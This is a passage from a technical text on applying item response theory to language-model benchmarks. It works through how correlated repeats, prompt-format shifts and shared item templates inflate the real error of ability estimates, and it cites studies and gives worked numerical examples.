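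The correlation could be negative, since being asked again may suggest to the model that its first answer was wrong. If the chance of success is 0.4 after a right answer and 0.6 after a wrong one, the correlation is −0.2. The model may also correct mistakes on its second attempt and so succeed more often than on its first. The calibrated curve, which describes first attempts, would then not fit second attempts.

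Different items in one conversation can affect each other in the same way, for example when the solution to one contains the method for the next. Zhou and colleagues note that a provider's caching could violate independence even when requests are separate. If the service returned a stored answer to a repeated request, that answer would be a copy instead of a new draw. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* also notes that separate sessions make approximately independent repeats easier to obtain but do not guarantee them.

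### How closely repeated answers agree

Several studies have repeated items in separate requests. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 language models at temperature 1, with one item per request. Three items appeared twice with identical prompts, which gave 150 possible pairs of answers, 139 of them valid. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of the valid pairs, and their correlation was 0.550 once the answers to each item were standardized.

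This correlation is not ρ, because the items ask for a number on a rating scale and have no right answer. More importantly, it is computed across models that differ in the traits the questionnaires measure, and those differences alone would make a model's two answers similar. If trait differences and model-by-item effects are additive, the correlation at a fixed trait level can be at most 0.550. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.06 even if all 139 pairs were independent. The rate of exact matches is harder to interpret than the correlation, because it would be high for any item on which nearly all models choose the same number.

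Plisiecki and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.915 for 35 items that recur in different questionnaires with the same response scale. They computed it from each model's average over the 35 items, and averaging removes much of the sampling noise in single answers.

In a larger study, *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) had one model, GPT-5-mini, answer 15 attitude questions in the role of each of 1,000 people from the European Social Survey, three times in separate calls. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.825 and ranged from 0.645 to 0.947 across the questions. By coincidence, 70.5% of the pairs of answers matched here too, and all three answers were identical in 57.9% of cases. The personas are the test-takers in this design, so differences between the people described again contribute to the correlation.

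For scored tasks, studies usually compute the correlation between repeats across items within one model. This removes differences in ability but includes differences in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the items with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, exactly as its ability predicts. Across items, its repeats have a correlation of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. But for a given item at fixed ability, ρ is 0, and every repeat is worth as much as a new item with the same parameters. A correlation across items is therefore an upper limit on the average ρ.

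With this caution, the scored tasks show strong agreement:

- In the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, the correlation between runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed or failed a problem on all five runs in about 80% of cases. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for the average score by only 14%. Most models ran at temperature 0.3, and the correlation would probably be lower at higher temperatures.
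- Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether candidate answers agreed with a reference answer, ten times each at temperature 0.7. On the benchmark's balanced half, the correlations lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Zhang and Martinez computed their correlations separately for correct and incorrect candidate answers, so the true label does not inflate them. The remaining variation could still come from ordinary differences in item difficulty. In one prompt condition they asked each model to rate the item's difficulty. Adjusting for this rating removed at most 35% of the excess variance, and less than 15% for four of the six models they could compare. But the models' ratings may measure difficulty poorly, so this doesn't prove that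 the rest consists of model-by-item effects.

Their results also show that ignoring dependence can bias an estimate as well as make it look too precise. A statistical model that treated the ten ratings as independent underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings. When the ratings are strongly correlated, most items receive either ten positive ratings or none. If the ratings were independent, this unanimity would imply that the judges rarely make mistakes.

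*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested how stable a model's answers to a single item are. It drew 50 answers per item from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on six benchmarks and randomly split each item's answers into two halves. On all six, the answer distributions of two halves were much closer when the halves came from the same item than when they came from different items. This supports a stable solve probability for each model and item, although difficulty contributes to the contrast between items here too.

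*ReasonBENCH* (2025) separates the two more directly. It divided the variance in repeated runs of models and reasoning strategies among several factors. The largest included item difficulty, system-by-item interactions and system-by-benchmark interactions, while differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1%. Most of the chance variation in single answers falls into the unexplained quarter of the variance, so the study does not give a value for ρ, but it suggests that model-by-item effects are substantial.

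### Repeats in the fractional-response model

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* offers a method for fitting the two-parameter model to repeated answers and to the probabilities that some interfaces report. It works as follows:

1. The expected answer follows the usual curve, μ = 1/(1 + exp(−1.702a(θ − b))). The constant 1.702 only changes the unit of discrimination, so the value a = 1.5 used above corresponds to 0.88 here.
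2. Right-or-wrong answers and reported probabilities of the correct option both have the expected value μ, by assumption.
3. For each model and item, the analyst adds the right answers and the reported probabilities to get a total Y, and counts the observations to get W. Three right answers in five attempts and reported probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 give Y = 4.3 and W = 7.
4. The estimates are the values that minimize the sum of W log(1 + exp(η)) − Yη over all models and items, where η is the logit of μ. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the ordinary likelihood with its sign reversed. For probabilities it is not a true likelihood, but its slope, Wμ − Y, still averages 0 at the true parameters.
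5. The algorithm updates the abilities with the item parameters fixed, then the item parameters with the abilities fixed, and rescales. It repeats these updates until the estimates settle.

To compute the standard error of an ability estimate, the method clusters a model's answers by item and assumes independence only between clusters. This allows repeated answers to the same item to be correlated, as do the clustered standard errors that Miller derived for language model evaluations in 2024. Clustering by item does not account for dependence between different items.

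The ability estimate gives every repeat the same weight, which is harmless if all items are repeated equally often but can seriously reduce its precision otherwise. Suppose an evaluator asks 39 items of the 40-item test once and the remaining item 100 times, with ρ = 0.36. The repeated item supplies 100 of the 139 answers, but these are equivalent to only about 2.7 independent answers. The true standard error rises from 0.21 to about 0.58, while the nominal standard error falls to 0.11. Clustering may not capture the full increase, because the ability estimate shifts to fit the repeated item, leaving that item with a small residual.

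The paper tests the method on simulated data with no model-by-item effect. The simulation draws each model's ability and each item's parameters, computes μ, and then generates five right-or-wrong answers, each correct with probability μ. Models of equal ability therefore have the same probability of solving an item, so τ = 0, ρ = 0, and five repeats give as much information as five independent answers. The simulated probability reports scatter around μ, but the simulation draws a new deviation for each repeat, so the deviations average out. The standard errors closely matched the actual spread of the estimates, but this was tested only with independent repeats, where clustering had nothing to correct.

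The omission also affects the comparison between the two types of answer. At μ = 0.5, a simulated probability report has variance 0.0121, compared with 0.25 for a right-or-wrong answer, so the standard error from probabilities is about 4.5 times smaller. Adding a model-by-item effect with τ = 0.3, while keeping the noise in the reports the same, reduces this advantage. With five repeats per item, the average right-or-wrong answer has variance 0.09 + 0.16/5 = 0.122 and the average report has variance 0.09 + 0.0121/5 = 0.092, so the standard error from probabilities is only 13% smaller.

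The Beta-IRT model in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) instead uses one observed success rate for each language model and item. It assumes that these rates vary around the curve according to a beta distribution with precision φ and variance P(1 − P)/(1 + φ). With enough repeats to make sampling noise negligible, ρ = 1/(1 + φ), so ρ = 0.36 corresponds to φ = 1.78. With few repeats, φ also reflects sampling noise. Further repeats make each rate more exact but don't add terms to the likelihood, so they can't produce the false precision that comes from treating repeats as 400 separate items.

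*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* has real data that roughly indicate ρ at fixed ability. For 22 models, it compares option probabilities from one public leaderboard with right-or-wrong answers from another, both on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When the answer is a single token, its reported probability is the solve probability at temperature 1, which differs from the curve mostly because of the model-by-item effect. The standard error therefore reflects τ² when computed from probabilities and P(1 − P) when computed from right-or-wrong answers. If the two sources were otherwise alike, the squared ratio of the first standard error to the second would estimate ρ.

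| Subject | Questions | Standard error from probabilities | Standard error from right-or-wrong answers | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 0.031 | 0.084 | 0.14 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.09 |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 0.104 | 0.206 | 0.25 |

These are the three largest subjects, and their ratios would put the ceiling at roughly 4 to 11 effective answers per item. But the sources also differ in their prompts, and the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates, at which the same items carry different amounts of information. The values apply only to one-token answers at temperature 1. A model that reasons at length before answering could have a much higher or lower ρ.

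## One prompt format for the whole test

A prompt format can affect every answer in the test, whereas a model-by-item effect makes only repeats of the same item dependent. The format is the fixed text that an evaluator puts around each item, including the instruction, option labels, separators and line breaks. Most evaluators use one format throughout the test.

Small changes to the prompt format can greatly affect a model's answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points in several open models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reports that when Oh and Demberg relabelled the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences that GPT models had shown in earlier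 work reversed. How a format changes an ability estimate depends on whether it affects all models alike and all items alike.

### Three kinds of format effect

Suppose an evaluator switches from lettered options to numbered ones, and every model then performs as if its ability had dropped by 0.3. This is equivalent to adding 0.3 to every item's difficulty. If the calibration also used numbered options, the estimated difficulties already include the shift and the ability estimates are unaffected. If the calibration used letters, every ability estimate is 0.3 too low. Models tested with numbers are still ranked correctly among themselves, but their estimates can't be compared with those of models tested with letters. A shift common to all models can also differ from item to item, which still only changes the difficulties. A common shift causes no local dependence, because something that is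 the same for all models cannot make some models of equal ability do better than others.

A second kind of shift differs from model to model. With numbered options, one model may perform 0.2 above its average over all formats and another 0.2 below. This shift is the format effect in the extended equation, and it changes the model's estimated ability. Among models with the same average ability, those suited to the format do better on all the items, so answers to different items are correlated.

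The third kind is specific to a combination of model, item and format. For example, a model might misread one arithmetic question only when the option labels are also numbers. If the evaluator asks each item once, this acts like a model-by-item effect. It flattens the item's curve but leaves local independence intact, provided that the effects on different items are unrelated. Repeats in the same format share the effect, which raises their correlation ρ. If the evaluator changes the format between repeats, each repeat has a new effect.

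### The error floor

Let θ be a model's ability averaged over formats, u its own shift in the chosen format, and s the standard deviation of u across models. The items depend on the model only through θ + u, so that sum is what the analyst estimates. The estimate differs from the sum by sampling error, with variance 1/information, and the sum differs from θ by u. The two errors are unrelated, so their variances add:

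total error = √(s² + 1/information)

Adding items increases the information but does not change s, so the total error never falls below s. The 40-item test has information 22.5, so its nominal standard error is 0.211. With s = 0.2, its total error is √(0.04 + 0.0444) = 0.291.

| Items, all in one format | Nominal standard error | Total error with s = 0.2 | How often the nominal 95% interval contains θ |
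|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.211 | 0.291 | 85% |
| 160 | 0.105 | 0.226 | 64% |
| 400 | 0.067 | 0.211 | 46% |
| 4,000 | 0.021 | 0.201 | 16% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.200 | 0% |

It takes 400 items in one format to reach the precision that the usual formula promises for 40.

This loss comes from a small correlation, about 0.02 between any two answers in the example at fixed θ. But 40 items form 780 pairs, and their covariances raise the variance of the number of right answers from 10 to nearly 19. *Ask Which, Not How Good* derives a similar limit for benchmarks graded by language models. If a particular judge favours a particular system, only adding judges, not items, can reduce the resulting error.

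Giving two models the same format doesn't remove the problem, because only the shift common to both cancels when their scores are compared. Suppose one model's ability is 0.3 higher than the other's, and each model also has its own shift with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between these two shifts has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2 = 0.283, so the format has a 14% chance of putting the weaker model ahead, even with unlimited items.

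### Why residual checks miss a uniform shift

A model with θ = 0 and u = 0.2 has the same chance of answering each item correctly as a model with θ = 0.2 and u = 0, so no amount of data from that one format can distinguish them. Residual checks such as Yen's Q3 subtract the fitted model's predictions from the answers and look for correlations in what remains. Those predictions use the estimated ability, which already includes u, so the shift causes no correlation in the residuals. The shift is also absorbed in calibration. With s = 0.2, the models' abilities in the chosen format have variance 1.04 instead of 1, and rescaling them to variance 1 raises every discrimination by about 2%.

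Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, a study of the Open LLM Leaderboard, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They consider an unmodelled trait z, such as "format adherence", meaning how reliably a model follows the format's instructions. Each item j has a continuous latent response, and the model answers correctly when this response exceeds a threshold:

latent response to item j = λ(j) × θ + c(j) × z + noise(j)

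Here λ(j) is the strength of the item's dependence on ability, and c(j) is the strength of its dependence on the trait. A question that demands an answer in a precise layout would have a large c. Let θ have variance 1 and z variance σ², and let θ, z and the noise terms be independent. For two different items j and k,

covariance = λ(j) × λ(k) + c(j) × c(k) × σ²

An analyst who leaves out z and assumes independent noise can explain the covariance only with the first term, so the second is left over as residual covariance. Hardy and colleagues write this second term as b_a·b_b·σ², where b_a and b_b are the two strengths. They conclude that with enough models, a test for residual covariance will generally detect the trait.

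The two results agree because a uniform shift is the exception to this rule. In the extended equation, discrimination multiplies both ability and the shift, so c(j) is proportional to λ(j) for every item. If c(j) = λ(j), the covariance becomes λ(j) × λ(k) × (1 + σ²), which a model with ability alone can reproduce if the variance of ability rises from 1 to 1 + σ².

Four items with λ = 1 and σ² = 0.2 show the difference. If c = 1 for all four, every covariance is 1.2, and a single ability with all strengths equal to √1.2 fits perfectly. If c = 1 for the first two items and 0 for the other two, the first two have covariance 1.2 and every other pair has covariance 1. No single ability can produce this pattern, because matching the other five pairs requires all four strengths to equal 1, which leaves the first pair with a residual covariance of 0.2.

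Real formats probably fall in between, and the visible part may then be much smaller than the harmful part. Suppose z has variance 1, λ = 1 for all items, and c is 0.3 for half of the items and 0.1 for the rest. The average of 0.2 acts as a uniform shift with s = 0.2, so it adds 0.04 to the error variance of ability. The deviations of 0.1 from this average leave residual covariances of only about 0.01, positive within each half and negative between the halves. For items with a = 1.5, that is a residual correlation of less than 0.01. Hardy and colleagues use about 3,000 models in each analysis, which gives an estimated correlation a sampling error of about 0.02. An analyst would have to combine many pairs of items to see the pattern, and would still miss the uniform shift.

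### Experiments with several formats

A study has to give the same items to several models in several formats to separate the three kinds of format effect. Hung (2026) used this crossed design in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* to study what language models prefer. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing memory between conversations, using five "instruments", or ways of asking. For example, one instrument offered a choice between two outcomes, and another asked for an exchange rate between them. Hung repeated each combination five times at temperature 1.

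Hung used generalizability theory to divide the variance in scores among the factors and their combinations. The outcomes here correspond to test items and the instruments to prompt formats, though a preference has no right answer.

| Source of variance | Share | Counterpart in a scored test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% | Differences in item difficulty |
| Instrument by outcome | 29.7% | Format shifts common to all models, differing by item |
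| Model by outcome | 2.7% | Model-by-item effects |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 18.6% | Effects particular to model, item and format |
| Differences between repeats | 31.1% | Randomness of sampling |

The instrument's largest effect was common to all models. In a scored test, a common effect of this size would make item difficulties calibrated in one format unreliable in another, but it would not cause local dependence.

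The last two kinds of model effect in the table distinguish one model from another, and 87.6% of their combined variance depended on the instrument. Some of this could be estimation noise, so Hung simulated studies of the same size with no instrument effect. The share exceeded 36.5% in only 5% of them. The published variances imply that, once the effects common to all models are removed, two answers by the same model about the same outcome correlate at 0.41 if they come through the same instrument and 0.05 if they come through different ones. Ten repeats through one instrument therefore carry as much information as 2.1 independent answers, while ten answers through ten instruments carry as much as 6.9.

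The study cannot provide a value of s. The instruments used different scales, so Hung standardized each model's scores within each instrument, which removes any uniform shift. The instruments also differed by much more than punctuation. Two instruments that located a threshold on a scale gave similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.86, but forced choice had correlations of −0.29 and 0.01 with them. Changing letters to numbers would probably matter less.

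The analysis excluded three of the eight models because they gave too many answers that could not be scored. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were usable, compared with only 37% of those from Hermes 3, an open model, whose unusable answers were mostly malformed. The share of usable answers also varied by instrument. It was 72% for the exchange-rate questions and 92% for a scale described in words. In a test that marks unusable answers as wrong, such differences would act like the format-adherence trait.

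The shares are uncertain because only five models are left. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how uncertain such estimates can be. It crosses five models with four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that supplies a model with prompts and tools). The model-by-benchmark term accounted for about 59% of the random variance. The coefficient for how well differences between models would carry over to other scaffolds and benchmarks was 0.58, 0.37 and 0 in three alternative analyses, and all three intervals included zero. Hung's main result was more stable and stayed between 78% and 93% when any one model was left out, but that check doesn't show how well the result would hold for a new set of models.

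Switching language is a larger change than switching option labels. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each. Within a single model, switching language raised some scores and lowered others, so a uniform shift describes the effect poorly.

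### Language model judges under altered prompts

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies an item response model to language models that grade texts and images. Each of seven judges received four versions of every grading prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Choi and colleagues fitted a graded response model, which extends the two-parameter model to ratings with several levels. The text or image being graded takes the place of the test-taker, so θ is its quality. Each version of the prompt takes the place of an item, with its own discrimination and thresholds between ratings.

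They measured consistency by how much quality varied among samples that received the same rating. They computed this variance for each prompt version and divided its standard deviation across versions by its mean. They considered a ratio below 0.1 acceptable. Most ratios for text were below 0.3 and some were below 0.1, while ratios for images ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. Larger models were usually more consistent on text but not on images. More detailed instructions improved consistency in many text tasks.

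The reliability of the estimated image qualities was between 0.80 and 0.96, well above the usual minimum of 0.7, even though the judges' ratings of images had almost no correlation with human ratings. The model estimates quality from what the four prompt versions have in common. If a judge consistently overrates an image, all four ratings contain the error, and it becomes part of the estimated quality. A uniform format shift becomes part of an ability estimate in the same way. High reliability across four similar prompts therefore shows that the judge is consistent, but not that it is measuring the right thing.

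### PromptEval

Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to estimate how one model's accuracy varies over a large set of prompt templates. These are prompt formats with a gap for the question. PromptEval applies a Rasch-type model to one language model at a time and puts the template in the test-taker's place:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(template's effect − item's difficulty)))

The evaluator runs a small, balanced selection of template-item combinations, estimates template effects and item difficulties, and uses the fitted model to predict the missing answers. On the MMLU benchmark, the method estimated the distribution of accuracy over 100 templates with about as much compute as two ordinary runs. It assumes that a template shifts all items by the same amount on the logit scale, so the fitted model has no term for a template that suits only some items.

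The full data covered 15 open models, 100 templates and the 57 subjects of MMLU. For most models, scores with the best and worst templates differed by around 10 percentage points on a typical subject. The differences were much smaller when averaged over subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. The best templates varied between models, so a shift common to all models explains little of the variation. For a typical model, the best templates also varied between subjects, which is why the differences shrank in the average.

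These numbers allow a rough guess at s. If accuracies over 100 templates follow a normal distribution, the range between the best and worst is about five standard deviations, so a range of 10 points implies a standard deviation of 2 points. In the 40-item example, one unit of ability corresponds to 37.5 points, so 2 points correspond to a shift of about 0.05. The total error would be 0.217 instead of 0.211 with 40 items, and 0.085 instead of 0.067 with 400. On this evidence, s = 0.2 is large for a multiple-choice benchmark, since it would require a standard deviation of 7.5 points. But many real items are less discriminating or far from the model's level, and for those items the same 2 points would correspond to a larger shift in ability.

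Maia Polo and colleagues also varied the prompt for a language model judge that compared four models of similar capability. Some of the 100 templates raised the scores of all four models, but the ranking of the models also changed in 36% of the templates.

### Format sensitivity in newer models

Much of the evidence for extreme prompt sensitivity comes from older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which Meta released in 2023. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They attribute much of the reported sensitivity to scoring methods. Some evaluations compare the probabilities of the listed options instead of scoring what the model would have written. Others accept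 only exact wording, so a correct answer phrased differently counts as wrong. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed.

If they are right, part of the format effect comes from the grader. A template that prompts longer answers would lower the score under strict matching even if the model solved the same problems. The ability estimate would still be wrong by the same kind of shift, but a better grader could correct it without changing the format.

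*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares three families of prompts, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and also finds that prompts and their interactions with the model account for little variance relative to other sources.

Sensitivity probably also differs between models, in which case no single s describes them all. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples. Models that use all their parameters for every token were generally less sensitive than those that use only some. They measured how each word combination's contribution to an answer's score changed between two templates. Most of the important contributions changed even when the answer stayed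 the same, so the results do not translate directly into shifts in ability.

Results from other tasks are less reassuring. Hung's experiment included several models from 2026 and still found a strong dependence on the instrument. The disagreement may come partly from the tasks, since wording can affect answers less when a question has one right answer than when it asks about preferences. The effect of the prompt also depends on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas.

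Some common analyses cannot isolate the shift that limits precision. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, estimates the average effects of option labels, delimiters and separators across models. All three effects were significant, but averaging over models captures only the shift that models share. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates a model's variance into item difficulty, prompt changes and differences between runs. Its prompt component combines a shift shared by all items with effects on single items, and the shared shift limits the precision of a long test far more. Estimating s requires a study that gives current models the same scored items in several formats, and an analysis that includes a model-by-format term.

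### One stated format or an average over formats

The shift is an error only if the test is meant to measure ability averaged over formats. In that case the quantity of interest is θ, and the correct standard error for the 40-item test is 0.291 when s = 0.2. If the test is meant to measure a model's ability in one stated format, the quantity of interest is θ + u. Answers are locally independent given θ + u, so the nominal standard error of 0.211 is correct. The answers and the point estimate are the same in both cases.

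A single format lets other evaluators reproduce the result exactly, and a company that always uses the same prompt has little reason to care how its model would perform with another. Averaging over formats requires someone to decide which ones to include and how to weight them, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave the choice of prompts open. Including odd formats that nobody uses would make a model look less dependable than it is in practice.

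The case for averaging over prompt formats rests on how people use the results. Readers are likely to draw a general conclusion from a leaderboard that ranks one model above another, and few would accept a conclusion limited to prompts with lettered options and a colon after the word "Answer". Lin argues more generally that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score. Lin also treats prompts with equivalent meanings as parallel forms, the testing term for interchangeable versions of a test. On that view, differences between their scores are measurement error.

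Maia Polo and colleagues suggest percentiles over templates as an alternative to the average: the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for users with no experience of writing prompts. If the shifts are normally distributed with s = 0.2, the 95th percentile lies 0.33 above the average ability, so a test in one randomly chosen format would underestimate the expert's result by 0.33 on average, in addition to its random error.

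Anyone who treats formats as a sample also has to say which changes leave the test the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts prompts as interchangeable only if they keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Choi and colleagues are stricter, accepting small edits such as synonyms but regarding a grading prompt with fully paraphrased sentences or a new structure as a new instrument. The two standards disagree about a thoroughly reworded instruction, but under both, replacing multiple choice with free answers produces a different test. Hung's five instruments would mostly count as different tests too, so the low agreement between them would partly reflect differences in what they measure.

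## Items made from a shared template

A template shifts a model's answers only on the items made from it, whereas a prompt format shifts them throughout the test. Shifts from different templates can partly cancel out, so the loss of precision depends on how many templates a test has and how many items come from each.

### How families of items arise

The classic example in educational testing is a reading passage followed by several questions. A candidate who misunderstands the passage tends to miss most of the questions. Psychometricians call this group of items a testlet. *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) gives mathematical diagrams as another kind of shared material.

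Evaluators of language models often use programs to generate item families. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, so that a program can generate new variants and compute their answers. Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, extended the templates to 15 languages and drew 20 variants of each. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tests whether language models share human illusions about time, uses 6,684 pairs of short stories made from 115 templates. Item families can also arise when no program generates them. Li and colleagues suspect that shared templates or topics explain the few strongly dependent item pairs in the benchmarks they used for ATLAS.

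In one of the mathematics templates, the question was how much more likely a person is to roll a number above 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are 50% and 25%, so the intended answer is 25 percentage points, but "twice as likely" is also a reasonable answer. Suppose a program makes ten variants by changing the name, the threshold and the number of rolls. With three even numbers in a row, for example, the second probability is 12.5%, so the difference is 37.5 points and the ratio is 4. A model that computes differences can solve all ten, while one that computes ratios fails them all, even if the two models have the same ability on the rest of the test. After the first few answers, the evaluator knows which reading the model uses, and the remaining variants add little information.

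Enevoldsen and colleagues found such ambiguities by reviewing the templates that Claude Opus 4.8 answered incorrectly. They corrected this one by asking for the answer in percentage points.

### Content, wording and memorised sources

Answers to the dice variants could remain dependent even if the ambiguous phrase they share were made clear, because the variants also share content. All of them require multiplying the probabilities of independent events, and a model that misapplies this rule will miss most of them.

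Memorisation of the source question is another possible cause, and its effect depends on what the model has memorised. Memorised solution steps help with every variant that uses the same steps, while a memorised final answer helps only with the original question. A model that replies "25" whatever the numbers will fail the variants. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple changes, which leave the solution steps intact, from hard ones, which require different skills. It found subtle forms of memorisation that go beyond recalling a text word for word.

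*Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) generated variations of 100 of its 522 university competition problems. Accuracy fell sharply on the variations, which the paper attributes to memorisation. In the multilingual study, variants were also harder than the original questions, by an average of 0.297 logits, enough to lower a 50% success rate to about 43%. The difference varied little between languages and had no detectable relation to how much text in a language is available online. This is evidence against memorisation of the English questions as the main explanation, although the training data may also have included translations.

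Rewording a task without changing its solution isolates the effect of wording. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that reverse-engineer software, renamed and paraphrased challenges that each model had already solved. On picoCTF, a collection of security puzzles, this changed no model's solve rate by more than 5 percentage points. But models could recall some picoCTF solutions from the descriptions alone, so success after rewording may reflect either analysis or memory. To tell which, an evaluator also needs new problems that require the same method but have no published source.

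### The testlet model

Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, modified a standard item response model to include a random effect shared by the items in a testlet. For the two-parameter model, the equation is

logit(P) = a(θ − b + γ)

γ is the template effect from the extended equation. It has one value for each combination of model and template, and its variance across models is σ². If σ² = 0, the equation reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model.

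The testlet model is a special case of the bifactor model. A bifactor model makes each item depend on ability and on one other trait specific to its group, and estimates the strength of each dependence separately. In the testlet model, the same discrimination a multiplies both ability θ and the template effect γ, so within a single template an analyst can't distinguish γ from extra ability, just as with a uniform format shift. With several templates, the analyst can estimate σ², the variance of γ, because items from the same template are more strongly correlated than items from different templates.

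*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies a testlet model to language models that grade students' answers. Each student response is an item, and the responses to one question form a testlet, so each grader has an overall ability and a separate deviation from it for each question. The paper uses the Rasch form, with equal discriminations, because estimating one for each of the many responses would add too many parameters.

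*The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets* (Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke) points out that a testlet model needs enough items per testlet to estimate the testlet effects and enough test-takers to estimate the variance of those effects. A calibration sample of a few dozen language models may be too small to estimate that variance.

They also note that the model allows only positive association within a testlet. Memorisation can produce negative association. Suppose half the language models of a given ability have memorised the answer to the source question. They always solve it, but solve a variant with probability 0.2. The other half solve each with probability 0.5. The answers to the source question and the variant then have a correlation of −0.18, which no value of σ² can reproduce, since a variance can't be negative.

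### How much information a template can give

Within one template, γ limits precision in the same way as a format shift does over a whole test. If the template has m items, each with Fisher information I, the sampling variance and the variance of γ add up:

error variance = 1/(mI) + σ²

Information is the reciprocal of the error variance:

effective information = mI / (1 + mIσ²)

In the 40-item example, each item has information I = 0.5625, so ten items from one template have a nominal information of 5.625. If σ² = 0.5, their effective information is only 5.625/(1 + 2.8125) = 1.475. As m grows, this value rises toward a limit of 1/σ² = 2, because even unlimited variants would determine only the sum θ + γ.

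If γ is independent across templates, effective information adds up over them. Four templates with ten items each give 5.90, so the standard error is 1/√5.90 = 0.412, nearly twice the nominal 0.211. The same calculation gives the following standard errors for other ways of composing a 40-item test:

| Templates | Items per template | Standard error if σ² = 0.1 | Standard error if σ² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
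| 40 | 1 | 0.217 | 0.239 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.264 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.233 | 0.307 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.264 | 0.412 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.307 | 0.543 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.380 | 0.738 |

Bradlow and colleagues' simulations likewise found that the overstatement of precision depends on the variability of the testlet effects and on the testlet design.

The formula is approximate. It treats the estimates as normally distributed, which is rough for ten right-or-wrong answers. It also assumes that I does not depend on γ, but a large γ moves the solve probability away from 0.5, which makes answers less informative. Counting right answers provides a check on the formula. With σ² = 0.5, two answers from one template have a correlation of about 0.19 at fixed ability, so the number of right answers has a standard deviation of 5.2. The expected number rises by about 12.2 per unit of ability, so the standard error is 5.2/12.2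 = 0.43 instead of 0.412.

How far the nominal standard error understates the true one also depends on the calibration. The value a = 1.5 is the discrimination given γ. An analyst who leaves γ out of the calibration will find flatter curves, with a discrimination of roughly 1.2, which gives a nominal standard error of about 0.26. The true error is then about 1.6 times the nominal one instead of twice.

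Finally, the formula assumes that the analyst weights each template according to its effective information. The ordinary ability estimate does this when all templates have the same number of similar items. If 37 of the 40 items come from one template and the other three each come from their own template, the formula gives a standard error of 0.56, but the ordinary estimate has a standard error of about 0.69 because the large template dominates it.

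### Clones of unequal difficulty

Items from one template can also differ in difficulty. A variant asking for 17.5% of 48 is probably harder for every model than one asking for half of 48. *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning* (Glas and van der Linden, 2003) proposes a multilevel item response model for this problem. Item cloning means generating many items from one parent to enlarge an item bank and reduce the cost of writing it. The model gives each family of clones its own distribution of item parameters. An analyst can then use a new clone without calibrating it first, because the family's distribution indicates how difficult the clone is likely to be.

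This variation is uncertainty about the items, whereas γ is a difference between models. Suppose the clones in a family have difficulties with a standard deviation of 0.4, and an analyst assigns each clone the family's average difficulty. If every model answers the same ten clones, the average difficulty of those clones will typically differ from the family's average by 0.4/√10 ≈ 0.13. The ability estimates from those clones all shift by about that amount, so the ranking of the models hardly changes. Using more clones reduces the error, and calibrating each clone removes most of it.

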